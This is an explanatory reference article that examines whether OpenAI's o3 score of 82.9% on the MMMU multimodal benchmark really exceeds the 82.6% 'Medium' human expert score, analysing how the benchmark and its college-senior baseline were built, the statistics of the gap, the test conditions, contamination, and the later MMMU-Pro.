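# OpenAI's o3 and the human expert scores on the MMMU benchmark (April 2025)

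## What MMMU tests and what OpenAI reported for o3

On 16 April 2025 OpenAI released o3, a language model that works through a problem at length before it answers. It is multimodal, meaning it accepts images as well as text. OpenAI reported that o3 scored 82.9% on MMMU (Massive Multi-discipline Multimodal Understanding and Reasoning), a 2023 test of about 11,500 college-level questions that come with circuit diagrams, X-rays, sheet music and other images. Yue, Ni and colleagues (2023), who created the test, also gave part of it to college seniors and published the Worst, Medium and Best expert scores. The Medium score is 82.6%, 0.3 percentage points below o3's, and people often read this as AI reaching the level of the median human expert.

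OpenAI itself wrote in its release post (2025) that o3 "sets a new SOTA" on several benchmarks, including MMMU. SOTA ("state of the art") means the best result so far, so the claim ranks o3 against other models. The text of the post contains no MMMU percentage (the scores were in a chart) and no comparison with people on that test. In a companion post of the same day, *Thinking with images* (2025), OpenAI again compared its new models only with earlier ones. It also listed MMMU under "STEM question-answering", although the test has sections on music and literature. Launch coverage such as The Decoder's *OpenAI’s new o3 and o4-mini models reason with images and tools* repeated the state-of-the-art claim and also left out human experts.

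OpenAI repeated the number in August 2025, in a table in *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers*. The table lists o3 at 82.9% on MMMU with high reasoning effort, a setting for how long a model works on a problem before it answers. The smaller o4-mini, released the same day as o3, scored 81.6%, one point below the Medium expert score. OpenAI's notes to the April and August posts describe changes to o3's figures on other tests, but neither set mentions MMMU.

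### Building the test

Yue and colleagues started from the common university majors and kept those in which images regularly carry useful information. They dropped law and linguistics because they could not find enough suitable questions with pictures. The remaining 30 subjects fall into six disciplines: art and design, business, science, health and medicine, humanities and social science, and technology and engineering. Technology and engineering accounts for about 26% of the questions and science for 23%, compared with 9% for humanities and social science.

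More than 50 university students, including some of the paper's co-authors, then collected questions in their own majors from textbooks and online sources, and wrote new ones where needed. To reduce the risk of contamination, the team advised them to pick questions whose answers were in a separate document or at the back of the book. If a question and its answer appear together in a model's training data, the model can recall the answer instead of working it out. The precaution makes recall less likely but cannot rule it out, since the back of the book may be in the training data too.

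This produced about 13,000 questions. The MMMU team looked for duplicates by comparing wording and source URLs, corrected formatting and typos, and sorted the questions into four levels of difficulty. They then removed the "very easy" level, roughly 10% of the collection. Of the remaining 11,550 questions, they rated 28% easy, 45% medium and 27% hard. These ratings are the team's own judgements, but they are consistent with the results of GPT-4V, the OpenAI model that scored highest in the original evaluation. It scored 76.1% on the easy questions in the test set, 55.6% on the medium ones and 31.2% on the hard ones.

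About 94% of the questions are multiple choice. The rest are open questions with a short answer, such as a number. Nearly all have an image in the question itself, and about 7% have several. In some, the answer options are images. For example, one music question asks which of four harmonic intervals is constructed incorrectly, and each option is shown in musical notation.

The authors split the collection into three parts:

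| Part | Questions | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Development set | 150 (5 per subject) | Worked examples to put in a model's prompt |
| Validation set | 900 (30 per subject) | Choosing prompts and settings; the human experts also took this part |
| Test set | 10,500 | The main evaluation of models |

Answers to the validation questions are public. The project's page, *A Massive Multi-discipline Multimodal Understanding and Reasoning Benchmark for Expert AGI*, announces that an evaluation server for the test set opened in December 2023. The two sets weight subjects differently. The validation set has 30 questions each on accounting and marketing, while the test set has 380 on accounting and 181 on marketing.

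### A sample question, and how the scoring works

One mechanical engineering question asks for the minimum horizontal velocity at which a boy must throw a rock from point A to clear an obstruction at point B. The options are 18.014, 24.014 and 28.014 metres per second. The distances appear only in the drawing, which puts A 10 metres higher than the top of the obstruction and 40 metres away from it horizontally.

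The solution has two steps. A rock thrown horizontally falls as fast as one that is simply dropped, so the time it takes to fall a height *h* is

t = √(2h/g) = √(2 × 10 / 9.81) ≈ 1.428 seconds,

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. In that time the rock has to cover 40 metres, so its speed must be 40 / 1.428, or about 28.01 metres per second. The answer is the third option.

Yue and colleagues wanted the test to measure perception, knowledge and reasoning. This question requires all three, because a model must read the distances off the drawing, know the formula for falling bodies, and put the steps in the right order. GPT-4V calculated the fall time correctly, but then used the irrelevant time for a fall of the full 26 metres from A to the ground and chose the second option, 24.014. Yue and colleagues classed this as a reasoning error. Of the 150 GPT-4V mistakes they examined in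 this way, they attributed 35% to perception, 29% to missing knowledge and 26% to reasoning.

That reply has another error, because the last formula GPT-4V wrote does not produce 24.014. With its sign corrected, the formula gives about 21.1 metres per second (calculated for this reference from the model's intermediate figures). The model most likely drifted toward a number on the list. Yue and colleagues describe the same behaviour in another mechanics question, where GPT-4V's result matched none of the options and it chose the closest one. Multiple-choice questions allow this, and the closest option will sometimes be correct.

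Open questions are harder to guess because they offer no answer options. The conference version of the paper (Yue, Ni and colleagues, 2024) includes one from electronics, which asks for the voltage across a transistor in a circuit diagram. The solver has to take the component values from the diagram. Five volts across 4,000 ohms gives a current of 1.25 milliamperes. That current through a 5,000-ohm resistor uses up 6.25 of the 10 volts supplied, which leaves 3.75 volts.

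In the MMMU paper's evaluation, a program marks the answers. Models tend to write out their reasoning, so the program searches each reply for the phrases and numbers that state a conclusion and compares only those with the answer key. If it finds no valid answer to an open question, it marks the reply wrong. If it finds none to a multiple-choice question, it picks an option at random, so an unusable reply to a four-option question still has a one-in-four chance of being marked correct. This matters most for weak models that often fail to give a clear answer. For GPT-4V, failures to extract the answer accounted for only 1% of the 150 mistakes analyzed in the paper.

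The final score is accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly. Choosing at random gives 22.1% on the validation set and 23.9% on the test set. This is about what one would expect, since guessing would give 23.5% if 94% of the questions had exactly four options and every open question were answered wrong (a calculation made for this reference). Always choosing the most frequent option in each subject does slightly better, at 26.8% on the validation set. GPT-4, given the text of each question but not the images, scored 34.9%. A model that scores 30% on MMMU is therefore doing little better than guessing, and only scores somewhere above that are useful for measuring ability.

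### The link to "Expert AGI"

The full title of the MMMU paper ends with "for Expert AGI". AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a loose term for AI that matches or surpasses people at most tasks. In 2023 Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to make it more exact with a scale that rates a system on how broad its abilities are and how well it performs compared with skilled adults. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such definitions, a "Competent" system (Level 2) performs at least at the 50th percentile of skilled adults, and an "Expert" system (Level 3) at least at the 90th.

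Yue and colleagues aimed at Level 3 because Morris and colleagues associate it with the point at which AI starts to replace human labour in many industries. The scale did not come with a ready set of tests. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), by Google researchers, still describes a lack of empirical grounding in this area and treats the 2023 levels as a first step. Yue and colleagues reasoned that college exams were the natural place to look for a comparison with skilled adults, since universities already use them to assess such adults in each field. Earlier benchmarks based on exams used only text, and those with images mostly asked about everyday knowledge. ScienceQA was the closest to what they wanted, but it drew most of its questions from elementary and middle school.

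The MMMU paper says the benchmark is not a sufficient test for Expert AGI, for two reasons. Nobody has worked out which MMMU score corresponds to the 90th percentile of skilled adults, and college exams are only some of the tasks that such a system would have to handle. The paper does argue that a strong score should be necessary. On that view, a poor result would count heavily against calling a system Expert AGI, though a good result would only remove one objection. The paper presents this requirement as a belief, reasoning that an expert-level system ought to have broad and deep subject knowledge, and offers no separate evidence for it.

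The word "expert" has two meanings here. The Medium expert score comes from students whom the MMMU paper calls experts, while Level 3 ("Expert") requires performance at the 90th percentile of skilled adults. Even on the generous assumption that the Medium score marks the median skilled adult, a model that matches it has reached the 50th percentile on this one test, which is the threshold for "Competent".

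### The earlier claim about o1

OpenAI had compared a model with human experts on MMMU before. On 12 September 2024, it announced o1, the predecessor of o3, in *Learning to reason with LLMs* and reported a score of 78.2%, "making it the first model to be competitive with human experts". According to an appendix, the score was for the validation set, with one attempt counted per question, and OpenAI's previous model, GPT-4o, had scored 69.1%.

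The announcement does not specify which human score OpenAI had in mind. o1's 78.2% is 2 points above the published Worst expert score of 76.2% and 4.4 points below the Medium. "Competitive" is fair if it means within the human range, but o1 was near the bottom of that range. For GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, OpenAI recruited people with PhDs to answer the questions. The same post reported that o1 had surpassed them, and added that this did not make the model more capable than a person with a PhD in all respects. The post describes no such human testing for MMMU, so the comparison presumably rests on the scores from Yue and colleagues.

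Others interpreted the same 78.2% as falling short of human performance. According to Voronoi, a site that publishes data graphics, Stanford University's 2025 AI Index cited o1's MMMU score as evidence that multimodal understanding and reasoning was the only task on which AI systems had yet to catch up with humans. The evaluation company Vals AI ran MMMU itself and found o1 in first place, but in *MMMU Benchmark* it described the top models as "well below human expert performance". The first human figure it gave was the Best expert score of 88.6%. Much of the disagreement depended on which of the three human scores each writer used for comparison.

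Seven months after the o1 announcement, o3 slightly exceeded the Medium score. OpenAI did not repeat the comparison with experts in the text of its release. Stanford's assessment had changed by 2026, when *Inside the AI Index*, from the university's institute for human-centered AI (Stanford HAI), listed multimodal reasoning among the areas where leading models "meet or exceed human capabilities".

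## How the human expert scores were made

The human scores come from 90 college seniors, three for each of MMMU's 30 subjects. Yue and colleagues selected them "to represent a wide range of experts" and gave each student the 30 validation questions in their own subject. The students could consult their textbooks but could not search the internet.

The versions of the MMMU paper from November and December 2023 had no human expert scores. Yue and colleagues added the scores to the project's leaderboard on 31 January 2024, after the test was released, and the paper's change log lists them among the additions of June 2024.

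*MMMU-Pro* (Yue, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the paper on a harder version of the test, adds that the students had to write out how they solved each problem, and argues that this made random guessing much less likely. An appendix allows a partial check by covering the students' answers to 577 of the 900 validation questions and separating answers with a detailed solution from those without one. The percentages below are calculated for this reference from those counts.

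| Score | Correct, with a written solution | Correct, without one |
|---|---|---|
| Worst | 413 of 508 (81%) | 22 of 69 (32%) |
| Medium | 462 of 532 (87%) | 12 of 45 (27%) |
| Best | 491 of 532 (92%) | 20 of 45 (44%) |

(The appendix has an apparent misprint in the column for the Worst students' answers without a solution, where one number repeats the number next to it. The totals still fix the right count.)

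The students behind the Medium score left out the solution on about 8% of these questions. When they did, they were right 27% of the time, about what blind guessing would get with four options. Those 12 correct answers account for about 2 percentage points of their score. The Best students were right 44% of the time when they left out the solution. Some of them may have known the answer and not bothered to explain it, but lucky guesses also help a student get the top score.

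Neither paper reports how the team recruited the students, where the students studied, whether the team paid them or how much time they had. These details affect the scores. Thirty college-level problems with written solutions are a lot of work, and a student who is short of time or has little incentive to do well will probably make more mistakes.

The textbook rule may have made the human scores somewhat too high. Many of the questions came from major textbooks, which often print the answers at the back, so a senior whose course used the same textbook could in principle have found both the question and its answer there. Neither paper reports whether this happened or whether the team checked for it.

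### Scores by discipline

Yue and colleagues give the three human scores for each discipline and overall. The number of correct answers, shown in brackets, was calculated for this reference by multiplying each percentage by the number of questions.

| Discipline | Questions | Worst | Medium | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Art and design | 120 | 80.8% (97) | 84.2% (101) | 89.2% (107) |
| Business | 150 | 78.0% (117) | 86.0% (129) | 90.7% (136) |
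| Science | 150 | 78.0% (117) | 84.7% (127) | 90.0% (135) |
| Health and medicine | 150 | 73.3% (110) | 78.8% (118) | 87.3% (131) |
| Humanities and social science | 120 | 74.2% (89) | 85.0% (102) | 89.2% (107) |
| Technology and engineering | 210 | 74.3% (156) | 79.1% (166) | 86.2% (181) |
| All | 900 | 76.2% (686) | 82.6% (743) | 88.6% (797) |

Two of the published percentages are slightly off. The 78.8% for health and medicine doesn't match any whole number of correct answers out of 150, since 118 would give 78.7% and 119 would give 79.3%. The correct count must be 118, or very close to it, because 119 would make the overall Medium score 82.7% instead of 82.6%. The 79.1% for technology and engineering corresponds to 166 out of 210, which rounds to 79.1% only if it is first rounded to 79.05%. Neither error affects the overall result.

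The counts add up to 686, 743 and 797. Dividing these totals by 900 questions reproduces all three overall scores. Since no student answered more than 30 questions, each total must combine the work of at least 30 people. The MMMU paper's statement that the "Best human expert achieves a validation accuracy of 88.6%" wrongly suggests that one person took the whole test.

The totals also depend on the mix of subjects. Health & Medicine and Tech & Engineering have the lowest Medium scores and together make up 360 of the 900 questions. Across the other four disciplines, the Medium score is 85.0% (459 of 540).

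### What "Medium" means

Yue and colleagues do not explain how they sorted the students into Worst, Medium and Best. They most likely ranked the three students within each subject by score. The Worst total would then be the sum of the lowest score from each of the 30 subjects, the Medium total the sum of each middle score, and the Best total the sum of each highest score.

Somebody must have sorted the students by their results. It is very unlikely that the team formed three panels, each with one student per subject, without looking at the scores, and then named the panels according to how well they did. A panel's total covers 900 answers, so luck would move it by only about 1.3 percentage points. The best and worst of three such panels would typically end up about 2 points apart (calculated for this reference, for students of equal ability). Real differences between students would widen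 the gap, but not by much, since each panel averages over 30 people. The published gap is 12.4 points.

The appendix to MMMU-Pro allows a more direct test because it gives the scores on the 577 questions by subject. If the team ranked students within subjects, the three scores (which MMMU-Pro calls Low, Medium and High) should rise from Worst to Best in most subjects. They do in 25 of the 30, counting ties as rises. In history, for example, the three students got 5, 8 and 9 of 10 questions right, and in mechanical engineering they got 13, 17 and 21 of 25.

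In the other five subjects, a lower-ranked student outscored a higher-ranked one. In art theory, finance, chemistry and psychology, the Medium student beat the Best student by one question. In geography, the Worst student got all 10 questions right, and the other two got 9 each.

These reversals are weak evidence against the reading. For each subject, the rows contain only 9 to 28 of the 30 questions each student answered. The geography student could easily have come last on the full set by doing badly on the 20 questions that the appendix leaves out. Occasional mismatches of one question are expected when a ranking based on all 30 questions is checked against only some of them. The reading is still an inference from the data, and the authors have not confirmed it.

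On this reading, the "Medium" score takes the middle of three students' scores in each of 30 subjects and adds them up. It describes a composite who knows accounting as well as the middle accounting student and music as well as the middle music student. It is not the median of a population of experts. To estimate that, a researcher would define the population (all final-year pharmacy students in a country, say, or all practising pharmacists), draw a sample from it and take the sample's median. The MMMU study does not define the population its three students per subject came from.

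For most purposes, one can treat the Medium score of 82.6% as the average score of the students who took part. All 90 students together gave 2,226 correct answers out of 2,700, or 82.4% (calculated for this reference from the rebuilt counts).

### How much of the spread could be luck

The range from 76.2% to 88.6% may reflect chance rather than differences in the experts' ability. On a test of only 30 questions, three equally good people are likely to get different scores, so ranking them by score would still produce a best and a worst.

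Suppose that every student had the same true accuracy of 82.4%, meaning the share they would get right over a very long series of similar questions. The standard deviation of a 30-question score, which is the typical distance between that score and the true accuracy, would then be

√(0.824 × 0.176 / 30) ≈ 0.070,

or about 7 percentage points. That is roughly two questions. When scores follow a bell curve, the highest of three lies on average about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, and the lowest lies equally far below it. Here that distance is 5.9 points. So the best of three identical students would average about 88.3%, and the worst about 76.5%.

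The published figures are 88.6% for the best and 76.2% for the worst. An exact calculation, which counts right and wrong answers instead of using a bell curve, gives almost the same result, with 88.2% for the best, 82.7% for the middle and 76.5% for the worst. All the figures in this calculation were produced for this report. So a study of 90 equally able students could have produced nearly the same three scores.

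The students may still have differed in ability. The calculation assumes that the team ranked students within subjects, that one answer does not affect the next, and that all questions are equally hard. The last assumption is false. The authors rated the questions from easy to hard, and the students' results differ a lot between subjects. In the rows from MMMU-Pro, the three physics students together got 70 of 72 answers right, while the three sociology students got 31 of 48.

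Luck produces a smaller gap between students when questions vary in difficulty, because a question that nearly everyone gets right or nearly everyone gets wrong hardly separates them. Giving each subject its own average accuracy, estimated from those same rows, reduces the expected gap between best and worst from 11.8 points to about 11.2. Differences in difficulty within a subject would reduce it further. For instance, if students had a 98% chance of getting each of 20 questions right and a 51% chance on each of the other ten, their average would still be about 82%, but luck alone would produce a gap of about 9.6 points. The students would then have to differ somewhat in ability to produce the published gap of 12.4.

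Luck probably explains most of the spread, and real differences between students explain the rest. This matters most for the Best score, which some writers use as the standard for human experts. If the 30 top students took another 30 questions each, many of them would lose their lead, and their combined score would probably fall below 88.6%. The Worst score would rise for the same reason. The Medium score is less affected, because picking the middle of three favours neither good luck nor bad.

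### Whether college seniors are experts

The MMMU paper uses "human experts" and "student experts" for the same people. This is somewhat reasonable, because the questions come from college exams, quizzes and textbooks, which are written for people much like a senior majoring in the subject. These students are specialists compared with the general public, but beginners compared with an engineer or a radiologist with ten years of practice.

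Medicine is the most awkward case because clinical training starts at different stages in different countries. In the United States, it usually starts after a first degree, so a college senior would not have begun it. Other countries admit students to medical school directly, so their final-year students would have had years of it. The MMMU paper does not specify which kind of student answered the clinical medicine questions. The MMMU-Pro appendix includes 18 of these questions, and the three students got 9, 10 and 15 of them right.

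Published guidance on human baselines (the human results against which researchers compare a model) does not set a minimum level of expertise. In *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022) accept comparisons with novices, experts or a mixture of the two. They ask researchers to decide which population they are interested in and to report the participants' experience. They also recommend describing how participants were recruited and giving some measure of how much they varied, such as a standard deviation or a 95% confidence interval.

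Many well-known baselines fall short of this. Cowley and colleagues criticize the evidence behind a claim in Stanford's 2021 AI Index that some models outperformed people on language tasks. They could not find out how many people had taken parts of the underlying test. They also cite a claim of superhuman image classification that rested on a single human annotator.

By that standard, the MMMU study is fairly well documented. Readers know how many students took part, how they were divided among the subjects, which questions they answered and what help they could use. The three published scores show some of the variation but, for the reasons above, are a poor substitute for a standard deviation. The main missing detail is how the students were recruited.

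Cowley and colleagues also advise against using members of the research team as participants, since they may bring systematic biases about how to do the task. Neither MMMU paper reports whether any of the 90 students who answered the questions had also helped collect them. A student who had helped collect the questions in a subject might well remember some of the answers.

Cowley and colleagues ran a demonstration study in which people sorted unfamiliar computer-generated objects into classes. They analyzed data from 134 participants, paid them roughly $15 an hour and collected 50 responses to each trial, compared with three per question for MMMU. The comparison is a little unfair, because anyone can sort made-up objects, whereas recruiting 50 people who can read an electronic circuit and another 50 who can read a pathology slide would cost far more. The MMMU team later estimated human scores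 for MMMU-Pro from the original MMMU data, citing the time and cost of a new study.

More recent guidance is similar. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, and considers much of it applicable to other fields. Under this standard, a report that uses a human baseline should describe the sample and how it was recruited, give statistics on human performance, and explain how the human test differed from the AI test. It should also describe how the researchers elicited the human performance. This would include details such as time limits and incentives, which are missing for MMMU.

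McCaslin and colleagues also cite a complaint from a 2025 paper by Wei and colleagues that some reports describe a model as "above human average" without defining the level of expertise behind the comparison. The MMMU paper identifies its participants as college seniors, but others often omit this when they shorten the result to "human experts". Readers may then picture practising professionals, whom the study did not test. Professionals might do better than the seniors in their own specialty, or worse on coursework they last saw twenty years ago, and the MMMU data don't show which.

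## Whether the two figures can be compared

The two scores are three questions apart. On the 900 validation questions, o3's 82.9% comes to 746 correct answers, and the Medium expert score of 82.6% comes to 743.

This conversion rests on an assumption, because OpenAI has not said which MMMU questions o3 answered or how many times it ran the test. In the August 2025 table, OpenAI labels the row only "MMMU". In the footnotes to the April release post, OpenAI reports averaging five runs on another test, tau-bench, but gives no number of runs for MMMU. The best evidence is the 2024 announcement of o1, where OpenAI specified the validation set and one attempt per question. The validation set is also more convenient, because anyone can mark it with the public answers, whereas Yue and colleagues score the test set through an evaluation server.

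The calculations in this section were made for this reference and assume that o3 answered each validation question once. If OpenAI used the 10,500 test questions instead, o3 and the students answered different questions, and a gap of three questions between their scores is meaningless.

### What a lead of three questions can show

Another 900 questions of the same kind would have given o3 a slightly different score. The standard error measures how large such differences typically are. Each answer counts as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, so if the share of right answers is *p*, the variance of a single answer is *p*(1 − *p*). Averaging *n* independent answers divides that variance by *n*, and taking the square root gives the standard error:

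√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*) = √(0.829 × 0.171 / 900) ≈ 0.0126,

or about 1.26 percentage points, which is 11 questions. A 95% range extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, from roughly 80.4% to 85.4%. As a check, the same formula gives 0.96 points for the run of o3 that Vals AI made on about 1,700 questions from MMMU-Pro, and Vals AI itself reports 0.95.

The Medium score is well inside o3's range. The Worst and Best scores are outside it, since o3 got 60 more questions right than the Worst students and 51 fewer than the Best. The Medium students and o3 may not be equally good, because o3's range runs from two points below the Medium score to almost three points above it.

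A comparison question by question would be more precise, but OpenAI has not published o3's individual answers. In the case most favourable to o3, it answered correctly all 743 questions that the Medium students got right, plus three more. The two sides would then differ on only three questions, all in o3's favour. If each side were equally likely to come out ahead on each of these questions, the same side would lead on all three by chance one time in four. The evidence for o3's lead would be weaker if it missed some questions that the students got right, so no set of answers consistent with these two totals could make the lead statistically significant.

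Either total could also change on a second try. OpenAI lists reliability among o3's limitations because the model may reason about an image differently on each attempt and is sometimes wrong. If 90 equally able students took the test, luck alone would typically change the Medium human total by about eight questions, assuming for simplicity that all questions are equally hard.

### The test conditions

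| Condition | o3 | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Reference material | No browsing | Textbooks, but no internet |
| Images | Could crop, zoom and rotate them | No special tools reported |
| Effort | High reasoning effort | Time limit not reported |
| Calculation aids | Use of Python not stated | Not reported |
| Subjects | All 30 | One each |

Access to textbooks gives the students an advantage over o3. *MMVU* (2025), a similar expert-level test that uses videos, reports its human score of 86.8% specifically for an open-book setting, which suggests that it treats access to books as part of the result. A student can look up a forgotten formula, while o3 has to rely on what it learned in training. But o3 learned from far more text than any student has read, so the students' advantage is probably smaller than it would be over a person without textbooks.

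The ban on browsing matters because a model with web access can look up the answers to a published test. In its release post, OpenAI describes models finding exact answers in blog posts that reproduce sample problems. When it tested models with browsing, it blocked some sites and used a second model to look for cheating. Its statement that o3 did not rely on browsing refers to "all perception benchmarks we've evaluated". OpenAI lists MMMU among the results in the next sentence, so the statement presumably applies to MMMU.

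Cropping and zooming raise o3's score, but they hardly make the comparison unfair, because a person can also lean closer to a diagram or turn the page around. o3 needs the help more, since OpenAI admits that the model still makes basic mistakes in reading images.

o3's score also benefits from high reasoning effort. OpenAI found that o3 kept improving when it had longer to think, so 82.9% is close to the best it could do at the time, and someone using a lower setting should expect a lower score. The students' level of effort is unknown. If they were short of time, their score understates what they could do, and o3's result looks better by comparison than it should.

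It is also unclear whether o3 could run code. In the August table, OpenAI notes "python enabled" beside a chart-reading test and "no tools" beside several maths and science tests, but gives no such note for MMMU. Python would prevent arithmetic slips in accounting or engineering questions, though the students may have had calculators, which would do much the same. OpenAI's later *Introducing GPT‑5.4* does specify that the model's MMMU-Pro score was "without tool use".

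OpenAI has also not described how it chose its MMMU prompt. A developer who tries several prompts on the validation set and reports the best result will get a slightly inflated score. On the day of o3's release, OpenAI updated the model's results on three other image tests to reflect a change in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a question. The gap between o3 and the human experts on MMMU is three questions, so a similar change could determine which of them scores higher.

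### One model against a pool of specialists

The Medium score pools the work of at least 30 students, while o3 answered the questions in all 30 subjects alone. An accounting student who got 82.4% in accounting and guessed everywhere else would score about 25% on the whole set. A real student would do better, especially in a neighbouring subject such as finance and with textbooks available, but to reach 82.6% overall they would have to read sheet music, pathology slides and circuit diagrams about as well as people who study them. Yue and colleagues did not test anyone outside their own subject, so there is no score for one well-educated person taking the whole test, though o3 would probably have beaten such a person easily.

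A model could match the pool overall without matching a specialist in each subject. A model with a total of 746 might get about 25 of 30 questions right in every subject, or it might get 28 right in half the subjects and fewer than 22 in the other half. In the second case, it would trail the specialists in many subjects.

Earlier models were uneven across subjects. In the evaluation by Yue and colleagues, GPT-4V scored 76.3% on the test set's humanities and social science questions and 41.7% on its technology and engineering questions. The Medium students' scores on the validation set ranged only from 78.8% to 86.0% across disciplines. A model that averages 83% has less room for such differences than one that averages 56%, but it could still fall behind specialists in several fields. OpenAI has not published o3's MMMU scores by subject, and no independent breakdown appears to exist.

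Even a breakdown by subject would be weak evidence, because a score on 30 questions has a standard error of about 7 points. o3 would have to beat a student by about six questions out of 30 before luck became an unlikely explanation. Showing that it matches specialists in every subject would require a much longer test in each one.

### Whether o3 had seen the questions

Anyone can now download the MMMU validation questions with their answers, so publishing the benchmark partly undid the MMMU team's precaution against contamination. In the system card for o3, OpenAI (2025) lists publicly available internet data among the model's training sources. It describes filtering the data for quality, personal information and harmful content, but does not mention removing benchmark questions. OpenAI may have removed them without saying so in the card.

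Outsiders cannot search o3's training data, so the evidence comes from open datasets that other developers use. *Bee* (2025) compared the images and text in one such dataset, which has 15 million training samples, with 66,682 test samples from several benchmarks, including MMMU and MMMU-Pro. It found 29 possible overlaps, none of them in those two benchmarks.

In *FineVision*, Wiedmann, Zohar and colleagues (2025) compared three open training collections with 66 benchmarks and found that 2.15% to 3.05% of the training images also appeared in the benchmarks. When they removed those images and retrained a very small model, its average score over 11 tests, including MMMU, fell by 2.7 to 3.7 points. A fall of that size would put o3 below the Medium score, but o3 is a much larger model, the average includes ten other tests, and some of the removed images may have been legitimate training material.

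Datasets often reuse an image with a different question, so *20/20 Vision Language Models* (2026) counts a sample as leaked only if both its image and its text match a test question. According to the paper, this check misses anything the underlying language model memorized during its earlier training.

Two studies give reason to worry about that kind of memorization. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) examined six leading models on MMLU, an older text-only test of academic subjects. On average, the models showed signs of having memorized 72.5% of the sampled questions, and their accuracy in law and ethics fell by 20 points when the questions were asked indirectly. MMLU has been public for longer than MMMU and its questions need no images, so the 72.5% figure can't be assumed to hold for MMMU. However, *Both Text and Images Leaked!* (2024) found contamination on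 image benchmarks too, in both open and proprietary models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o.

A model's claim to remember a question does not prove that it has seen the question before. In *VMMU* (2025), a study of Vietnamese exam questions with images, Google's Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered only 54% of the questions it claimed to recall, compared with 86% of the whole test.

A little leakage could explain o3's lead over the Medium students, but it would take far more to explain its lead over the Worst students. Suppose that o3 recalled the answers to a random share of the 900 questions and worked out the rest. Recalling 17 answers would be enough to create its three-question lead over the Medium students, since it would have got about 14 of those questions right anyway. Recalling 90 would add about two points to its score. Raising a model's score from the Worst students' 76.2% to o3's 82.9%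 would take about 250 recalled answers, or 28% of the set.

Leakage may have helped the students too, through their textbooks. Nobody has measured either effect, so it is uncertain which score gained more, but a model trained on large parts of the internet had more chances to be exposed to the published answers.

### The strongest case on each side

Few human baselines match a model's test as closely as this one. If OpenAI used the validation set, o3 and the students answered the same questions against the same answer key, so a badly worded question could lower either score. The students gave 2,700 answers in total, while some well-known comparisons rely on a single person. The Medium score is also almost the same as the average of all 90 students, so it is not an unusually low baseline chosen to favor the model. The students also had the advantage of using textbooks and answering questions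 only in their own subjects. On this view, o3's score is a real achievement, and a tie would have been equally impressive.

A different prompt, a second run, another group of students or 17 remembered answers could each reverse the order of the two scores, which is the first argument against comparing them. OpenAI has published too little about the test to estimate most of these effects, and the MMMU team has published too little about how the students worked. Even with complete records, the test would only compare o3 with these particular students, who are not a sample of any defined population of experts.

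Given these objections, the scores don't support the claim that o3 overtook the median expert, which depends on a lead of three questions. The objections matter much less to the claim that o3 scored about as well as the students on this set of questions, because that would still be true with an error of ten or twenty questions in either direction.

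## How later models and a harder version changed the picture

OpenAI's models improved quickly on MMMU until they reached the level of the students, then improved more slowly. GPT-4V scored 56.8% on the validation set in 2023, GPT-4o 69.1% in May 2024 and o3 82.9% in April 2025. GPT-5 scored 84.2% in August 2025, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025). When OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in March 2026, its table of vision results included the harder MMMU-Pro but not the original MMMU.

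During the GPT-5 launch livestream, a speaker introduced as Max, the head of OpenAI's post-training team, said that the model outperformed "most human experts" on MMMU, according to a transcript of The Sun's *LIVE* (2025). The written announcement of GPT-5 does not compare its MMMU score with human scores.

If OpenAI again used the validation set, GPT-5's 84.2% is 758 correct answers, 15 more than the Medium expert score and 39 fewer than the Best. (Question counts and estimates in this section without a named source are this report's own calculations.) GPT-5 therefore beat two of the three published human scores. But each of those scores combines students from 30 subjects, so this doesn't show that GPT-5 beat most of the 90 students.

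A rough estimate assumes that every student had a true accuracy of 82.4%, the group's average, and that GPT-5 had one of 84.2% in every subject. On 30 questions, GPT-5 would then beat about half of the students, tie with one in seven and lose to just over a third. On these assumptions "most" is barely true, and "about half" would have been safer.

### How MMMU-Pro works

Yue and colleagues released MMMU-Pro in September 2024, seven months before o3, after noticing that text-only models could answer some MMMU questions. One question shows a cartoon about the Grange, a 19th-century American farmers' organization, and asks which group supported it most strongly. Anyone who knows what the Grange was can choose "Western farmers" without looking at the cartoon. Another asks for the labels on a diagram of a virus infecting a bacterium. The text-only model Llama 3 70B replied that it could not see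 the image, but it still chose correctly because only one option listed the stages in their usual order.

To remove such questions, Yue and colleagues gave the MMMU questions without their images to four openly available language models. The models had to answer even if they responded that they needed the image. Each model tried each question ten times, and the team counted a question as answerable for that model if it was right more than five times. They dropped every question that was answerable for at least three of the four models. A model guessing at random among four options on each try would be right more than five times on only about 2% of questions, so luck alone would have removed very few. The team then drew 1,800 of the remaining questions at random, 60 per subject.

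They then raised the number of answer options from four to up to ten. GPT-4o wrote the extra options, Claude 3.5 filtered out poor ones, and people checked the results in two rounds. The reviewers also discarded 70 questions with no clear connection to their images, which left 1,730.

Finally, annotators displayed each question on a screen and took a screenshot or photo of it, varying the fonts and backgrounds. In this setting, the model receives only the picture and has to read the question from it. The official MMMU-Pro score is the average of the ten-option score and the score on these pictures.

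The table follows GPT-4o through the stages. The human scores for MMMU-Pro are estimates, explained below.

| Version | Random guessing | GPT-4o | Worst | Medium | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original MMMU, validation set | 22.1% | 69.1% | 76.2% | 82.6% | 88.6% |
| MMMU-Pro, four options | 24.9% | 64.7% | 75.4% | 82.1% | 88.6% |
| MMMU-Pro, ten options | 12.8% | 54.0% | 73.0% | 80.8% | 85.4% |
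| MMMU-Pro, screenshot or photo | 12.4% | 49.7% | 73.0% | 80.8% | 85.4% |

The extra options lowered GPT-4o's score by 10.7 points, more than either of the other changes. Part of the fall came from guessing becoming harder. If GPT-4o could answer some questions and guessed blindly on the rest, its 64.7% with four options implies that it could answer about 53% of them. With ten options it should then have scored about 59%. It scored 54%, so roughly half of the fall has another cause, most likely that the new wrong options included more near misses for a model that picks the option closest to its own result.

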